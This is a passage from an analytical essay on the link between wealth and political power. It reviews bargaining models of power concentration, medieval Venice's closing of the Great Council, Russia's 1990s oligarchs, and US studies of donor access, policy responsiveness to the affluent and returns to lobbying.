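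The main result assumes that the prize stays at 1 however many people compete for it. An appendix lets the prize change with the size of the group. With the values used in the simulations, equality at the cap stays stable at any group size if each extra player adds about 0.075 to the prize. A prize of 1 shared among twelve players is about 0.083 per person, so equality would remain stable if the prize grew in proportion to the population from then on.

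The result holds up under economic growth only if power is expensive to maintain relative to how much it affects conflicts, although Papazyan (2025) calls it "quite robust to economic growth" in the conference slides *Power Consolidation in Groups*. The appendix figure uses values under which each extra player would have to add 2.4, 32 times as much as under the simulation values. The paper treats an economy that grows in proportion to its population as the normal case. Under that assumption, the size of a society doesn't settle the question, which depends on how much there is to win per person relative to the price of influence.

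Faster growth wouldn't guarantee equality either. Without a cap, a dictator can respond to a larger prize by building up more power, so equality and dictatorship can both be stable in the same society.

If each person is a player, population growth can't explain why power would be concentrating now, because every country has always had far more inhabitants than the threshold of thirteen, even in decades when inequality was falling. Papazyan also allows the players to be social classes, parties or ethnic groups, and argues that a country can pass the threshold by becoming more fragmented. That version could explain a change over time, but testing it would require counting the groups, which the paper doesn't try to do.

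The players in the model never form coalitions. If a thousand people organised into two blocs, and each bloc acted as one player, they would be back in the two-player game, where equality is stable. Papazyan suggests that coalitions might counteract the concentration of power and plans to study them.

Coalitions may not be a reliable safeguard against the concentration of power, though. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) studies three players in an authoritarian state who share the spoils according to their power. Any one of them, or any two together, can start a conflict that removes the losing side for good. Two players sometimes join forces against the third even though both know they will turn on each other after they win, and this speeds up the concentration of power.

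Each player in the main model lives for one period and doesn't care what happens to their heirs, which is a strange assumption for a model of dynasties. Papazyan reports that the results stay the same if players look ahead but are fairly impatient. If they are extremely patient, equality at the cap becomes the only stable outcome. Reaching the cap takes a limited time and the benefits last forever, so every player who has fallen behind finds it worth catching up.

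Papazyan doesn't find the case of very patient players very insightful, but it reverses the main conclusion. Political parties, companies and wealthy families often plan more than a generation ahead, although few are likely to be patient enough. The argument also depends on the cap, because there has to be a level at which a player who has fallen behind has fully caught up. In Jeon and Hwang's model, patience prevents a dictatorship but still leaves two players with everything.

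Winners in the model consume what they win, so a player who has won ten times in a row has no more money to spend on power than one who has lost ten times. The feedback from power to wealth and back to power is therefore incomplete. Wealth matters only as the prize players compete for. Power concentrates because weaker players lose the motivation to compete, which would happen even if everyone had the same budget.

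Letting winners reinvest would probably make unequal outcomes more common, and it is the one missing feature that clearly could make the prediction too optimistic. Papazyan notes that unequal outcomes become more common if winning a conflict directly adds to a player's power. But players who could also invest in productive capital might prefer that to fighting over the prize. A follow-up paper is meant to examine whether fast enough growth could let societies escape oligarchy.

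Papazyan writes that the results need only mild conditions on how power affects the chance of winning. But these conditions exclude Yildirim's contest, in which a player's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. In that contest, extra power is worth more to a weak player than to a strong one. If power costs the same for everyone, equality is stable at any group size, and no dictatorship or oligarchy can last. Each player holds less power as the group grows. With a marginal upkeep cost of 0.30, each player would hold 0.24 units in a group of thirteen and 0.03 in a group of a hundred.

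A lot therefore depends on how much a small player gains from a first donation or lobbyist. In Papazyan's formula, that spending hardly matters against much stronger rivals, whereas in Yildirim's it is the most effective money anyone spends. Papazyan chose the first formula partly because giving powerless players some chance of winning is more realistic than giving them none. But that doesn't show that their next dollar is nearly worthless, and the paper doesn't test either formula against data.

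## Merchant Venice and post-Soviet Russia

Two well-studied cases show what rich people did with political influence once they had it, though neither is a clean test of these models. In medieval Venice, the richest merchant families turned their wealth into a hereditary right to govern, and the republic they ran lasted until 1797. In Russia, a few businessmen helped re-elect President Boris Yeltsin in 1996, but by 2004 two of them lived in exile and another was in prison.

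### How trade limited the doge

In principle, Venetians elected their head of state, the doge, but every doge between 810 and 1032 had a close relative who also held the office, and most came from three dynasties. Puga and Trefler (2014), in *International Trade and Institutional Change*, argue that long-distance trade ended this dynastic rule by enriching many new merchants, who could challenge a doge together though none could alone. The number of people who endorsed the doge's documents, a sign of social standing, rose from 65 in 960 to 128 in 982, and more than half of the names were new.

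In 1032 a silk merchant, Domenico Flabanico, became doge after leading a revolt against the ruling family. Doges could no longer choose their successors and now had to follow the decisions of a court of two judges. In 1172, after a disastrous naval expedition against Constantinople, a mob killed the doge. The leading merchants then set up a parliament, the Great Council. It wrote limits on what the doge could do into his oath of office and added more with each new doge.

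Poorer Venetians could join the trade through a partnership contract called the colleganza. In the usual version, an investor who stayed at home put up all the capital, bore any loss and took three quarters of the profit. The partner who travelled with the goods took the other quarter. In 1199 Zaccaria Stagnario, the grandson of a freed slave, sailed to Constantinople with 300 pounds of another man's money. By 1207 he held office there and was financing other people's voyages. Wealth brought political influence in this period, but the wealthy families kept changing.

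### The closing of the Great Council

Puga and Trefler matched 8,178 names on the Great Council's surviving lists to families. In the mid-1260s, 21 families held half of the seats. Thirty years later, 47 of the 162 families from the earlier period had lost all their seats, and 50 new families, most of them traders, held 13 percent. The Falier family, which had supplied two doges, fell from sixth place to seventeenth. The old families still held 87 percent of the seats, but many could see that they were losing ground to newcomers.

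After four similar motions had failed, the Great Council voted on 28 February 1297 to let the smaller Council of Forty decide who could sit on it. Older, powerful families controlled the Forty. Anyone who had been a member of the Great Council in the previous four years needed only 12 of the Forty's votes. Outsiders faced higher barriers, and from June 1310 they needed 30 of those votes and two thirds of the Great Council. The Forty had become gatekeepers, like committee chairs in the US Congress, but they controlled membership itself. In 1323 a final law restricted seats to men whose fathers and grandfathers had held them. Historians call this process the Serrata, or closure.

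It met violent resistance. In 1300 a commoner named Boccono and 11 associates forced their way into the council chamber, and the authorities executed them the same night. An armed revolt in 1310 failed partly because a storm kept two groups of rebels from coordinating. The council responded by setting up the Council of Ten, a security body with secret members, which soon had its own police force.

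The families in power also placated likely opponents by giving them seats on the Great Council. The council grew from about 415 members to about 950, and 107 of the 257 families on it in 1323 had held no seats just before the closure.

Puga and Trefler's model explains why the council grew before it restricted trade. In the model, a revolt succeeds if the people it would help outnumber the council's members by more than a certain factor, which is above 1 because the council controls the state's weapons. Suppose the factor is 3, and Venice is 10 percent rich, 30 percent middling and 60 percent poor. If the rich close the council, only the middling families lose, since the poor had no prospect of a seat, and the rich are just numerous enough to hold them off. But restricting trade also hurts the poor who travel as partners. To survive a revolt by all the commoners, the council's families must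 make up at least 25 percent of the population, so they first admit some of the newly rich.

### Who could still trade

The restrictions on trade followed within a decade. Between 1321 and 1329 the state took over organising the galley convoys, which carried the most valuable goods, such as silk, spices and bullion, and began to auction the right to operate each ship. Only nobles, meaning members of council families, could bid. A law of 1324 also barred merchants from shipping goods worth more than their assessed wealth.

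To measure the effect, Puga and Trefler collected 381 surviving colleganza contracts and counted how many involved a commoner, defined as someone whose family had no seat between 1261 and 1323.

| Period | Surviving contracts | Contracts with a commoner |
|---|---|---|
| 1073–1200 | 65 | 42% |
| 1201–1220 | 63 | 38% |
| 1221–1240 | 79 | 53% |
| 1241–1261 | 59 | 51% |
| 1310–1323 | 81 | 27% |
| 1324–1342 | 34 | 3% (one contract) |

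The traders who remained also came from more powerful families. The median merchant's family held about one seat per session in the mid-thirteenth century and about five by the 1330s.

The long decline is convincing, but the evidence for a sudden break in 1324 is weaker than the table suggests. One notary, the priest Felice de Merlis, drew up all 34 later contracts, and only 1 of them involved a commoner. Before 1324, 7 of his 44 contracts did, or 16 percent. If nothing had changed, a drop at least this large would still happen by chance about 6 percent of the time.

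Over the next two centuries, power also became concentrated within the nobility. At first many noble families shared the galley trade, because nobody could finance a ship alone. Later the richest families pooled their capital through marriage. Twelve families held half of the galley shares between 1495 and 1529. Some of them controlled whole convoys and fixed prices. In 1506 a merchant told his son to collude with the other galley operators to lower the price of wool in Valencia, and the operators later colluded again to raise the selling price in Venice.

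Puga and Trefler used 6,959 noble marriages to measure how well connected each family was. Only families that ranked in the top quarter by seats before 1297 reached the top tenth of the marriage network in the 1400s, and no family that first gained seats during the closure became important in the network.

Poorer nobles still had their votes. In 1367, on the fifth attempt and despite opposition from the richest families, they passed a law that made government appointments subject to the Great Council's approval. Later laws reserved some of the jobs for poor nobles. Their votes protected their income to some extent, but didn't give them a share of the galley trade.

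### What historians dispute about Venice

The rate at which families left the council fell from 1.2 percent a year before the Serrata to 0.14 percent afterwards. This supports Puga and Trefler, who reject an older tradition, the "myth of Venice", that treats the nobility as public-spirited and the Serrata as no great break.

The historian Stanley Chojnacki argued in 1973 that the council stayed open to new families for seven or eight decades after 1297. Guido Ruggiero later showed that Chojnacki's figures combined the rush of admissions before 1310 with the long stable period that followed. Historians also disagree about the revolts. Ruggiero sees opposition to the closure in the 1310 revolt, while Gerhard Rösch sees personal motives and William Hazlitt sees rivalry between clans. If Rösch or Hazlitt is right, the revolts are poor evidence for a model in which excluded merchants threaten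 the council.

The trade law of 1324 may also have had other aims, such as preventing tax evasion and keeping out foreigners, and commoners could still trade bulk goods on less profitable routes. The claim that inequality became extreme is the hardest to check because the only systematic record of wealth is a tax register from 1379, which can't show a change over time. Puga and Trefler rely on marriages instead, and their measure matches the register fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.74.

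### Russian companies and the 1996 election

Many of Russia's richest businessmen, the "oligarchs", bought their main assets from the state in the 1990s. The leading ones formed a private club in 1994 to limit competition among themselves and turn their wealth into political power, according to the journalist David Hoffman (summarised in Carnegie Endowment, 2002).

The best-known result was the loans-for-shares programme of 1995, which was the banker Vladimir Potanin's idea. According to *"Loans for Shares" Revisited* (Treisman, 2010), the government borrowed about $800 million from selected businessmen and gave them stakes in 12 large companies as collateral. If it didn't repay by September 1996, the lenders could auction the stakes and keep 30 percent of any profit. The government didn't repay, and the lenders usually sold the stakes to themselves. The auctions looked rigged. One took place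 in the Siberian town of Surgut on a day when the local airport was closed, and the winner was the pension fund of the oil company whose shares were on offer.

The prices are harder to judge. Mikhail Khodorkovsky's group paid $160 million for 45 percent of the oil company Yukos, about 45 percent less than the stake's stock market value in October 1995. Governments in emerging markets also sold shares at a discount, typically about 34 percent. The stake was worth only about $106 million at the end of 1999, and nearly $15 billion four years later. Treisman therefore argues that the buyers' gains were mostly a reward for taking enormous risks. But he compares the sale price with the price of ordinary shares, and a stake large enough to give control is usually worth more per share.

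The timing of the programme made the lenders' wealth and President Boris Yeltsin's hold on power depend on each other. The Communist candidate, Gennady Zyuganov, was likely to cancel the deals if he won the presidential election in the summer of 1996, so the lenders needed Yeltsin to win. Early that year only 8 percent of Russians said they trusted Yeltsin, according to Russian Life's *The Oligarchs and the President* (2004).

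*Moscow's Group of Seven* (Financial Times, 1996) reports that a small group of tycoons at the World Economic Forum in Davos agreed to stop the Communists and to bring in Anatoly Chubais, the architect of Russia's privatisation. One of them, Boris Berezovsky, later said they had decided to fund Yeltsin's campaign, according to Green Left's *Who rules Russia?*. Yeltsin won in July, the lenders kept the companies, and Potanin joined the government.

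But the shares may have won Yeltsin little extra support. Treisman points out that the tycoons had plenty of other reasons to fear the Communists. Vladimir Gusinsky won nothing in loans for shares, yet he put his television network, NTV, at the campaign's disposal.

Berezovsky's claim that seven bankers controlled half of the Russian economy was also greatly exaggerated. Treisman estimates that the revenues of the bankers' main industrial companies came to about 6 percent of GDP, and that adding their banks and other businesses might bring the total to 10 or 15 percent.

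### The oligarchs after 2000

The tycoons' club soon broke up. In 1997 the government sold a stake in the telecommunications company Svyazinvest at a high price, without rigging the auction for Gusinsky. Potanin won, and Gusinsky and Berezovsky used their press holdings to attack the officials responsible. The financial crisis of 1998 then ruined two of the leading business groups.

When Vladimir Putin succeeded Yeltsin, big business at first seemed to gain influence over the agenda. *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* (Guriev and Rachinsky, 2005) describes how the oligarchs took over a national business association, the RSPP, in 2000. Its leaders met Putin regularly, and the association drafted some important bills. It had the most success with lower taxes, land reform and freer movement of money across borders. Carmakers also obtained tariffs on imported used cars. The tariffs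 were worth $2,000 to $4,000 per car to them, when a Russian car cost $4,000 to $8,000.

By 2003, ten families or groups owned 60 percent of Russia's stock market, and 22 private business groups controlled about 40 percent of sales in Guriev and Rachinsky's sample of the country's largest firms. Most of those 22 groups did not originate in the loans-for-shares programme, so the programme explains more about how a few men gained political influence than about how Russia became unequal.

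This wealth didn't protect its owners from the president. Gusinsky and Berezovsky went into exile. In October 2003 the authorities arrested Khodorkovsky, who with his partners held the largest fortune of the 22 groups. That fortune was still worth about $24 billion the following spring, but the tax authorities then broke up Yukos, and the state oil company Rosneft took over most of what was left. Three months before the arrest, a poll found that 88 percent of Russians thought all large fortunes were illegally acquired, and 57 percent wanted criminal investigations of the rich. Putin could therefore move against an oligarch without much risk of losing public support.

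### Why no ruler could promise both

*Dictators and Oligarchs* (Guriev and Sonin, 2007) offers an explanation of why oligarchs might help create a ruler who then turns on them. The model has two oligarchs and a ruler. The amounts below are an example.

Each year the oligarchs can run their businesses honestly or steal from each other, for instance by bribing judges. If both are honest, each earns $30, and if both steal, each earns $10. If only one steals, the thief gets $50 and the victim gets nothing. Stealing pays better whatever the other does, so both steal and together they earn $20 instead of $60. A ruler can stop the theft at a cost of $10 a year.

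The oligarchs can appoint one of two kinds of ruler:

- Either oligarch can remove a weak ruler alone. If the ruler protects property, an oligarch can remove the ruler, rob the other and get $50. To prevent this, each oligarch would have to receive at least $50, but honest business only brings in $60 in total. The ruler lets the theft continue.
- Only both oligarchs together can remove a strong ruler, who has popular support. This ruler can stop the theft, but needs just one oligarch as an ally and can take everything from the other.

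Whether the oligarchs prefer a strong or a weak ruler depends on their recognition probability, which here means their chance of making the year's take-it-or-leave-it offer on how to divide the money. Suppose the ruler makes the offer 80 percent of the time and each of the two oligarchs 10 percent, and replacing a ruler costs nothing. When a strong ruler makes the offer, one oligarch gets the equivalent of $10 a year and the other gets nothing. When an oligarch makes it, that oligarch gets all of the $50 left after paying for protection. Before anyone knows who will make the offer, each oligarch expects $9 under a strong ruler and $10 under a weak one, so they choose the weak ruler and go on robbing each other. They would choose the strong ruler if their combined chance of making the offer were above 25 percent.

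Choosing a strong ruler is also irreversible. If one oligarch tries to organise the ruler's removal, the other gains more by selling the ruler their loyalty. Oligarchs in a volatile economy therefore tend to prefer a weak ruler, whom they can replace later.

A strong ruler becomes more attractive to oligarchs as their number grows. If any two oligarchs can remove the ruler, the ruler can safely rob only one at a time. Each oligarch's risk of being the victim is then one in two in a group of two, and one in twenty in a group of twenty. This assumes that the oligarchs can't organise a larger plot to remove the ruler and go back to stealing.

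The model fits the Russian case in several ways. The tycoons couldn't settle their own disputes, most of them backed Putin's promise of law and order, and he then moved against a few of them while the others kept their companies. But the victim in the model is random. In Russia, two of the victims had owned major news media, which suggests that Putin chose people who could influence the public agenda.

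The explanation for why the oligarchs accepted a strong ruler is also shaky. Guriev and Sonin suggest that high resource prices made secure property more valuable to them, but later argue that high prices can make stealing more tempting and a strong ruler less attractive. Because their theory allows for both effects, it can't predict whether oligarchs would accept a strong ruler.

The oligarchs may not have chosen Putin. Stack (2015), reporting on declassified American documents, describes Putin's candidacy as a compromise between pro-American oligarchs and conservatives who favoured a strong state. Braguinsky, in *Postcommunist Oligarchs in Russia*, objects that much of the debate rests on anecdotes and very small samples, such as the six men in Hoffman's book. Even Guriev and Rachinsky's study covers only 22 groups, mostly at a single point in time.

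Wealth still mattered in Russia. Forbes's 2008 list of billionaires included 87 Russians. The German broadcaster DW reports that Putin replaced the old oligarchs with his own friends. If so, power still led to wealth, but wealth now depended on the ruler's favour.

### Legal power and private influence

*Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) distinguishes de jure power, which comes from political institutions, from de facto power, which comes from money, weapons or organisation. Venetian merchants used their de facto power to obtain de jure power. After they closed the Great Council, nobles kept their seats even if they lost their fortunes, and newly rich commoners couldn't buy their way in. The Russian oligarchs had money, newspapers and access to the president, but no institution in which they could outvote him. The RSPP could draft a bill, but it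 had no legal power to stop a prosecution.

Venice also fits Guriev and Sonin's model poorly. Its nobles kept the doge weak, yet they didn't spend their energy robbing each other. In the model this is impossible, because oligarchs can't act together while a ruler is in office. Venice's nobles could act together through the Great Council. When Doge Falier tried to overthrow the Great Council in 1355, the Council of Ten quickly put down the attempt.

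The doges' own interests may also have helped. Polishchuk and Syunyaev (2014) argue in *Ruling Elites' Rotation and Asset Ownership* that rulers who own assets and expect to lose power have a reason to protect property, because they will need the protection themselves. Most doges after 1032 were merchants who couldn't choose their successors, so their families usually had to live under the next doge's rules. A Russian president who expects to stay in office for a long time has less reason to worry about a successor's rules.

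These institutions may not fully explain the difference. Venetian fortunes came largely from foreign trade, so a doge had not handed them out and couldn't easily take them away. Many Russian fortunes came from recent sales of state property that most of the public considered illegitimate. A Russian parliament of oligarchs might therefore have been just as vulnerable to a popular president as the oligarchs were individually.

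## Money and policy in rich democracies

Venice and Russia are single cases, but in today's rich democracies researchers can compare thousands of policies, legislators and firms. They know more about whether money buys political influence than about whether that influence makes its holders richer, and they disagree about both questions.

### What donors get from Congress

Interest groups tend to give money to politicians who already agree with them. A legislator who meets her donors might have met them anyway, so a correlation between donations and meetings does little to show that donations buy access. Correlations can also understate the effect of money. If donors concentrate on legislators whose support is uncertain and ignore reliable allies, the legislators who receive the most may look no friendlier than the rest.

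Kalla and Broockman's *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* avoided both problems with a randomised experiment in the summer of 2013. CREDO Action, a liberal group with about 3.5 million members, wanted House members to co-sponsor a bill banning a chemical. In each of 191 districts, the group recruited about a dozen of its own members who had donated to political campaigns, and emailed the representative's office to ask for a meeting.

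The researchers sorted the offices into groups of three with similar ideology, seniority and voting records. One randomly chosen office in each group read that the visitors were "local campaign donors", and the other two read "local constituents". The requests were otherwise identical.

| Who agreed to meet the group | Offices told "donors" (64) | Offices told "constituents" (127) |
|---|---|---|
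| The member of Congress or the chief of staff | 12.5% (8 offices) | 2.4% (3 offices) |
| Any senior official | 18.8% (12) | 5.5% (7) |
| Anyone at all | 51.6% (33) | 56.7% (72) |

Donors got no more meetings than constituents, but they met more senior people. If being labeled a donor made no difference, gaps as large as those in the first two rows would appear less than 1 percent of the time. The size of the effect is much less certain because the estimate is based on counts of eight offices and three.

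The experiment probably understates what large donors receive, because the email didn't claim that the visitors had given money to the legislator and gave no names or amounts. But it covers only one organization, one bill and the legislators of one party. Nine legislators co-sponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two experimental groups, and the House never voted on it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that money buys attention, but it provides almost no evidence on whether attention changes policy.

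Companies also seem to donate to legislators for their power over the agenda. Kalla and Broockman cite a study by Grimmer and Powell, who found that when legislators lose a committee seat, companies regulated by that committee tend to give them less. If companies donated only to help like-minded people win elections, the loss of a committee seat would hardly affect their donations. This agrees with Fouirnaies's finding on legislators with procedural authority.

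### Whose preferences become law

The best-known attempt to link money to policy is a 2014 study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a specific change in federal policy, and checked whether each change happened within four years. For each question they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and among people at the 90th percentile, whom they called affluent. They also recorded which side powerful interest groups took.

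The preferences of affluent Americans, average citizens and interest groups each predicted policy when Gilens and Page tested them separately. When they put all three into one regression, the coefficient was 0.76 for the affluent, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03 for average citizens. A change favoured by one in five affluent people had an 18 percent chance of passing, compared with 45 percent for one favoured by four in five. The chance stayed at about 30 percent whatever average citizens thought. Newspapers reported that the United States was an oligarchy, but Gilens and Page hadn't used that word for their own conclusion.

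The "affluent" in this study are not very rich. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, points out that the 90th percentile was a family income of about $155,000 in 2022, roughly what two public school teachers earn in Bakersfield, California. A family with that income can't fund a campaign. Gilens and Page suspected that multimillionaires and billionaires had much of the influence they detected, but their data included too few of these people to check.

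The regression also explains only 7.4 percent of the variation in outcomes. Crude measurement may account for some of the rest, but other causes could account for much of it. Bashir (2015) notes that even when neither income group favoured a change, it happened 23 percent of the time.

The most serious difficulty is that the two income groups want nearly the same things. Their levels of support across the 1,779 questions have a correlation of 0.94, which makes it hard to tell which group's preferences influence policy.

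Bashir tried to show that this makes the near-zero result unreliable. He simulated data in which average citizens had real influence, with a true coefficient of 0.41, and ran a regression like Gilens and Page's on it. In more than 20 percent of his trials, average citizens seemed to have almost no influence.

Gilens replied in 2016 that the simulation was faulty. Bashir converted the outcomes to yes or no after setting the coefficients, which lowered the true value from 0.41 to 0.30. He then kept only the roughly 5 percent of his artificial data sets in which each group's preferences, taken alone, predicted policy about as well as in the real data. The average estimate in those sets was only 0.11. When Gilens removed both steps, fewer than 1 percent of the estimates were near zero.

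The reply is convincing on this point. The result of the combined regression depends largely on how each group's preferences relate to policy separately and how the groups' preferences correlate with each other. Bashir kept only data sets that matched the real ones in these respects, so he came close to selecting his result in advance.

But the reply does not fix another weakness. Gilens and Page first corrected for survey errors shared by the two income groups, which lowered the correlation between the groups' preferences from 0.94 to 0.78. Enns finds that the results are very sensitive to the size of this correction, and argues that the correction is almost certainly too large.

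### Counting wins

A simpler approach is to look only at the questions on which the middle and the affluent disagreed. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win*, found that majorities of the two groups were on the same side in 1,594 of the 1,779 cases, or nearly 90 percent, and disagreed in the other 185.

| | Proposals | Adopted | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affluent in favour, the middle against | 107 | 40 (37%) | 67 |
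| The middle in favour, the affluent against | 78 | 20 (26%) | 58 |

The affluent won 98 times, when a proposal they favored passed or one the middle favored failed, and the middle won 87 times. This split of 53 to 47 percent could easily be chance. Bashir also reported 47 percent for the middle and concluded that average Americans get their way about as often as the affluent do.

However, a win rate is a poor measure of influence when most proposals fail. Only 60 of these 185 passed, so a group that opposes more of them tends to win more often, even without any influence. The middle opposed 107 proposals and the affluent opposed 78. If every proposal had had the same 32 percent chance of passing, whoever supported it, the middle would have won about 98 times and the affluent about 87. The actual result is almost exactly the reverse. *Do the Affluent Override Average Americans* (Bowman 2020)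 compared 22 definitions of disagreement and also concluded that win rates are unreliable.

Adoption rates are more informative, and they favour the affluent by 37 percent to 26. Branham and colleagues report a p-value of 0.05 for this difference, which matches a one-sided test. A two-sided test gives about 0.09, so the evidence for an advantage is suggestive but weak. It also falls far short of showing that average citizens don't count at all.

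Even a small advantage could accumulate, so Branham and colleagues also looked at whether the policies were liberal or conservative, which they could determine for 166 of the 185. The affluent got 15 conservative changes and 8 liberal ones against the middle's wishes, while the middle never got a conservative change that the affluent opposed. The affluent don't always want what would make them richer. One of their liberal wins, for example, was access to the abortion pill RU-486.

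Some of the 185 cases also concern the same decision. Bashir notes that at least nine questions about the North American Free Trade Agreement count in the data as separate victories for the affluent, although Congress approved the agreement once.

### A new analysis in 2026

Gilens's earlier work used a different method, which many later studies copied. He kept only policies on which support among the affluent differed by more than 10 percentage points from support among a poorer group. When he compared the affluent with people at the 10th percentile, 723 policies remained. The estimated effect of support was 0.46 for the affluent and 0.02 for the poor.

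Enns reproduced these numbers exactly and then argued that the method creates them. The cause is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within each of two groups disappears in the combined data. Suppose the affluent like half of all policies better than the poor do, the poor like the other half better, and in both groups each extra 10 points of support among the poor adds 4 points to a policy's chance of passing. Of the policies that the affluent like better, half have 30 percent support among the poor and pass 36 percent of the time, and half have 50 percent support and pass 44 percent of the time. Of the policies that the poor like better, half have 50 percent support among the poor and pass 28 percent of the time, and half have 70 percent support and pass 36 percent of the time. In the combined data, policies pass 36 percent of the time at every level of support among the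 poor.

To test this, Enns simulated policy that responds equally to the poor and the affluent. Gilens's method then gave estimates of 0.49 for the affluent and −0.01 for the poor, almost the same as in the real data. When Enns allowed the two kinds of policy to have different average chances of passing, the estimates from the real data were 0.31 for the affluent and 0.33 for the poor.

This doesn't prove that the poor have influence. Enns also simulated a world in which only the affluent influence policy and another in which only the poor do. In both, the corrected method gave nearly the same estimate for the two groups. As Enns says, the data therefore can't show whose preferences policy follows.

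The simulated world of equal influence isn't very equal, either, because it includes a bonus for policies that the affluent like better than the poor do. In Enns's estimates from the real data, such a policy has about three times the odds of passing as one that is just as popular among the poor but less popular among the affluent. Enns argues that this bonus isn't responsiveness, since policymakers have no way of knowing the difference in support between income groups, and that it may not even be an advantage. For example, 17 percent of the affluent and 6 percent of the poor supported a $700 million cut in Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, in 1986. A better chance of passing that cut would go against what most of the affluent wanted.

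The statistician Andrew Gelman questioned Enns about this in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”* (2026). Gelman accepted the statistical point but doubted that it changed the political conclusion much, because he found it hard to imagine that influence doesn't rise steeply between the 90th percentile and the very top. Enns agreed about the very top but replied that a study of the 90th percentile can't be evidence for that claim.

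The bonus deserves more attention than either of them gives it. Policies that appeal more to the affluent may be easier to pass for reasons unrelated to opinion polls, such as lobbying, politicians' own views or the interests of much richer people. If so, the bonus might be how a link from wealth to power appears in these data. Enns mentions these explanations too, but nobody has yet separated their effects.

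Enns compared the general public with interest groups, whose positions are almost unrelated to public opinion. The coefficients predicting policy were 3.11 for the public and 2.37 for business groups, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Policy therefore seems to follow public opinion even when the model includes business lobbies. But the public's preferences correlate at 0.95 with those of the affluent, so the same result could appear in a democracy that responds only to people with high incomes.

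Other American studies find smaller differences than Gilens did. Enns cites Brunner, Ross and Washington, who compared California state legislators' votes on 77 issues with how the poorest and richest neighbourhoods in their districts had voted on the same proposals. They didn't find that lower income meant less representation. *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*, a systematic review, describes European studies that echo the American finding of unequal responsiveness. According to Enns, some of the European work also covers only policies on which preferences differ by income, so it may have the same flaw.

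### Does it matter who is obeyed if everyone agrees?

Before the 2026 paper, Enns had argued that middle-income voters don't rebel because policy typically matches their preferences. Gilens objected in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, and Enns's *Reconsidering the Middle* quotes Gilens's argument that the middle doesn't get what it wants often enough to be satisfied. Enns agreed that representation by coincidence can be worrying, but thought it was more common than Gilens did.

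In Jeon's bargaining games, a player without power has no protection once the interests of powerful players change. Middle-income voters who win only because richer people happen to agree with them are in a similar position. Their win rate could stay high for decades and then collapse over a single issue, such as how to tax a new source of wealth.

### What never comes to a vote

All of these studies start from questions that pollsters asked. Gilens's data go beyond the bills before Congress, but they leave out any proposal that pollsters never asked about. If rich people use their influence to keep subjects out of public discussion, that influence won't show up in the data.

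One reader's comment on Gelman's post suggests that this might work by keeping any proposal off the agenda unless some part of the richest 1 percent supports it. The richest 1 percent disagree among themselves about almost everything else, so ordinary voters could have a lot of influence over the questions that remain, and studies of those questions would look reassuring. This is speculation, and the reader admits not knowing how to test it.

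Negative agenda power is the ability to block proposals. In the data that Branham and colleagues used, it matters more than the ability to get proposals adopted. Of the 185 proposals on which middle-income and affluent people disagreed, 125 failed. When the researchers included the poor, they found that most of the inequality in political influence came from middle-income and affluent people blocking policies that the poor favoured.

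Epp and Borghetto studied an earlier stage of politics, when legislatures choose which subjects to deal with, in nine European countries. They found that greater inequality goes with less attention to economic justice. A simple theory of democracy predicts the opposite, since a larger gap between the rich and everyone else should give more voters a reason to ask for redistribution.

The European finding fits the idea that wealth keeps some subjects off the political agenda, but it is a correlation between inequality and legislative attention, both of which change slowly. Inequality might reduce attention to these subjects, reduced attention might increase inequality, or a third development, such as weaker trade unions or new parties that campaign on immigration, might cause both. A comparison of legislative agendas also can't identify who kept a subject off them. Direct evidence would have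 to show a particular proposal that had support, an interest that wanted to stop it, and the decision that kept it from a vote.

The power to block new laws is most valuable to those who gain when nothing changes. If market forces are widening the income gap, a rich group that can block laws but not propose them will still get richer. In the bargaining models, a player gains mostly by passing proposals that take from the others, so the models may underestimate what a wealthy minority can achieve with only a veto.

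### What influence earns

Most evidence that political power increases wealth comes from companies, because their lobbying spending and profits are easier to observe than those of individuals.

The most quoted figure on returns to lobbying comes from *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009). A 2004 American law temporarily let multinational companies bring foreign profits home at a much lower tax rate. Alexander and colleagues found a return of more than $220 in tax savings for each dollar that companies spent lobbying for this provision.

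The money was real, but that number isn't a good estimate of the effect of a dollar of lobbying. The researchers chose a campaign that succeeded, and a fair average would include the failures. Companies that hadn't lobbied could use the tax break too, so any one company might have received it without lobbying. The companies with the most foreign profit had the most to gain from the law, and so the strongest reason to lobby.

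*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2016) covers all federal energy legislation in the 2007–2008 Congress, including bills that failed, along with the energy sector's lobbying. It estimates a model in which companies choose how much to spend to change a bill's chances. Lobbying had a very small effect on whether a policy passed, but the average return on lobbying spending was over 130 percent.

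These two results are compatible because policies can be worth so much to companies. Suppose a policy is worth $500 million to a company, and $1 million of lobbying raises its chance of passing by 0.46 percentage points. The expected gain is $2.3 million, a return of 130 percent, although the lobbying almost never changes the outcome. Lobbying can therefore have little effect on which bills pass and still be very profitable. Kang's estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how companies behave, since nobody can observe a bill's chance of passing.

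*Connecting to Power* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti, 2023) provides a more direct test, using Italian records on firms, workers and local politicians from 1993 to 2014. It counts a firm as connected if it employed a local politician. Connected firms were more likely to survive, and their revenue and employment grew faster, but their productivity didn't. Market leaders were much more likely to be connected than their competitors, and less likely to innovate.

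Firms might attract politicians because they are already successful, so the researchers also looked at close elections. They compared firms whose politician belonged to the side that narrowly won with firms whose politician belonged to the side that narrowly lost. Luck largely decides such elections, so the firms should be similar in other respects. Again, the firms on the winning side grew more without becoming more productive.

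This is the strongest evidence here that power brings in resources. It comes from close local elections in one country, where politicians decide on things like permits and local contracts, so it may not apply to national politics. Firms that employ councillors are not always trying to buy influence, because many local politicians keep ordinary jobs. But the design identifies the benefit of having a politician in power whatever the firm's motive for hiring that person.

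The Italian study also differs from most of the bargaining models, in which the prize stays the same size whoever wins it. Akcigit and colleagues estimate that, for the whole economy, the benefits of connections are smaller than the losses from slower growth and from workers and capital staying in less productive firms. Ali's auction model has a similar loss, because equal bidders have no reason to make the prize bigger.

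### The case against a strong link

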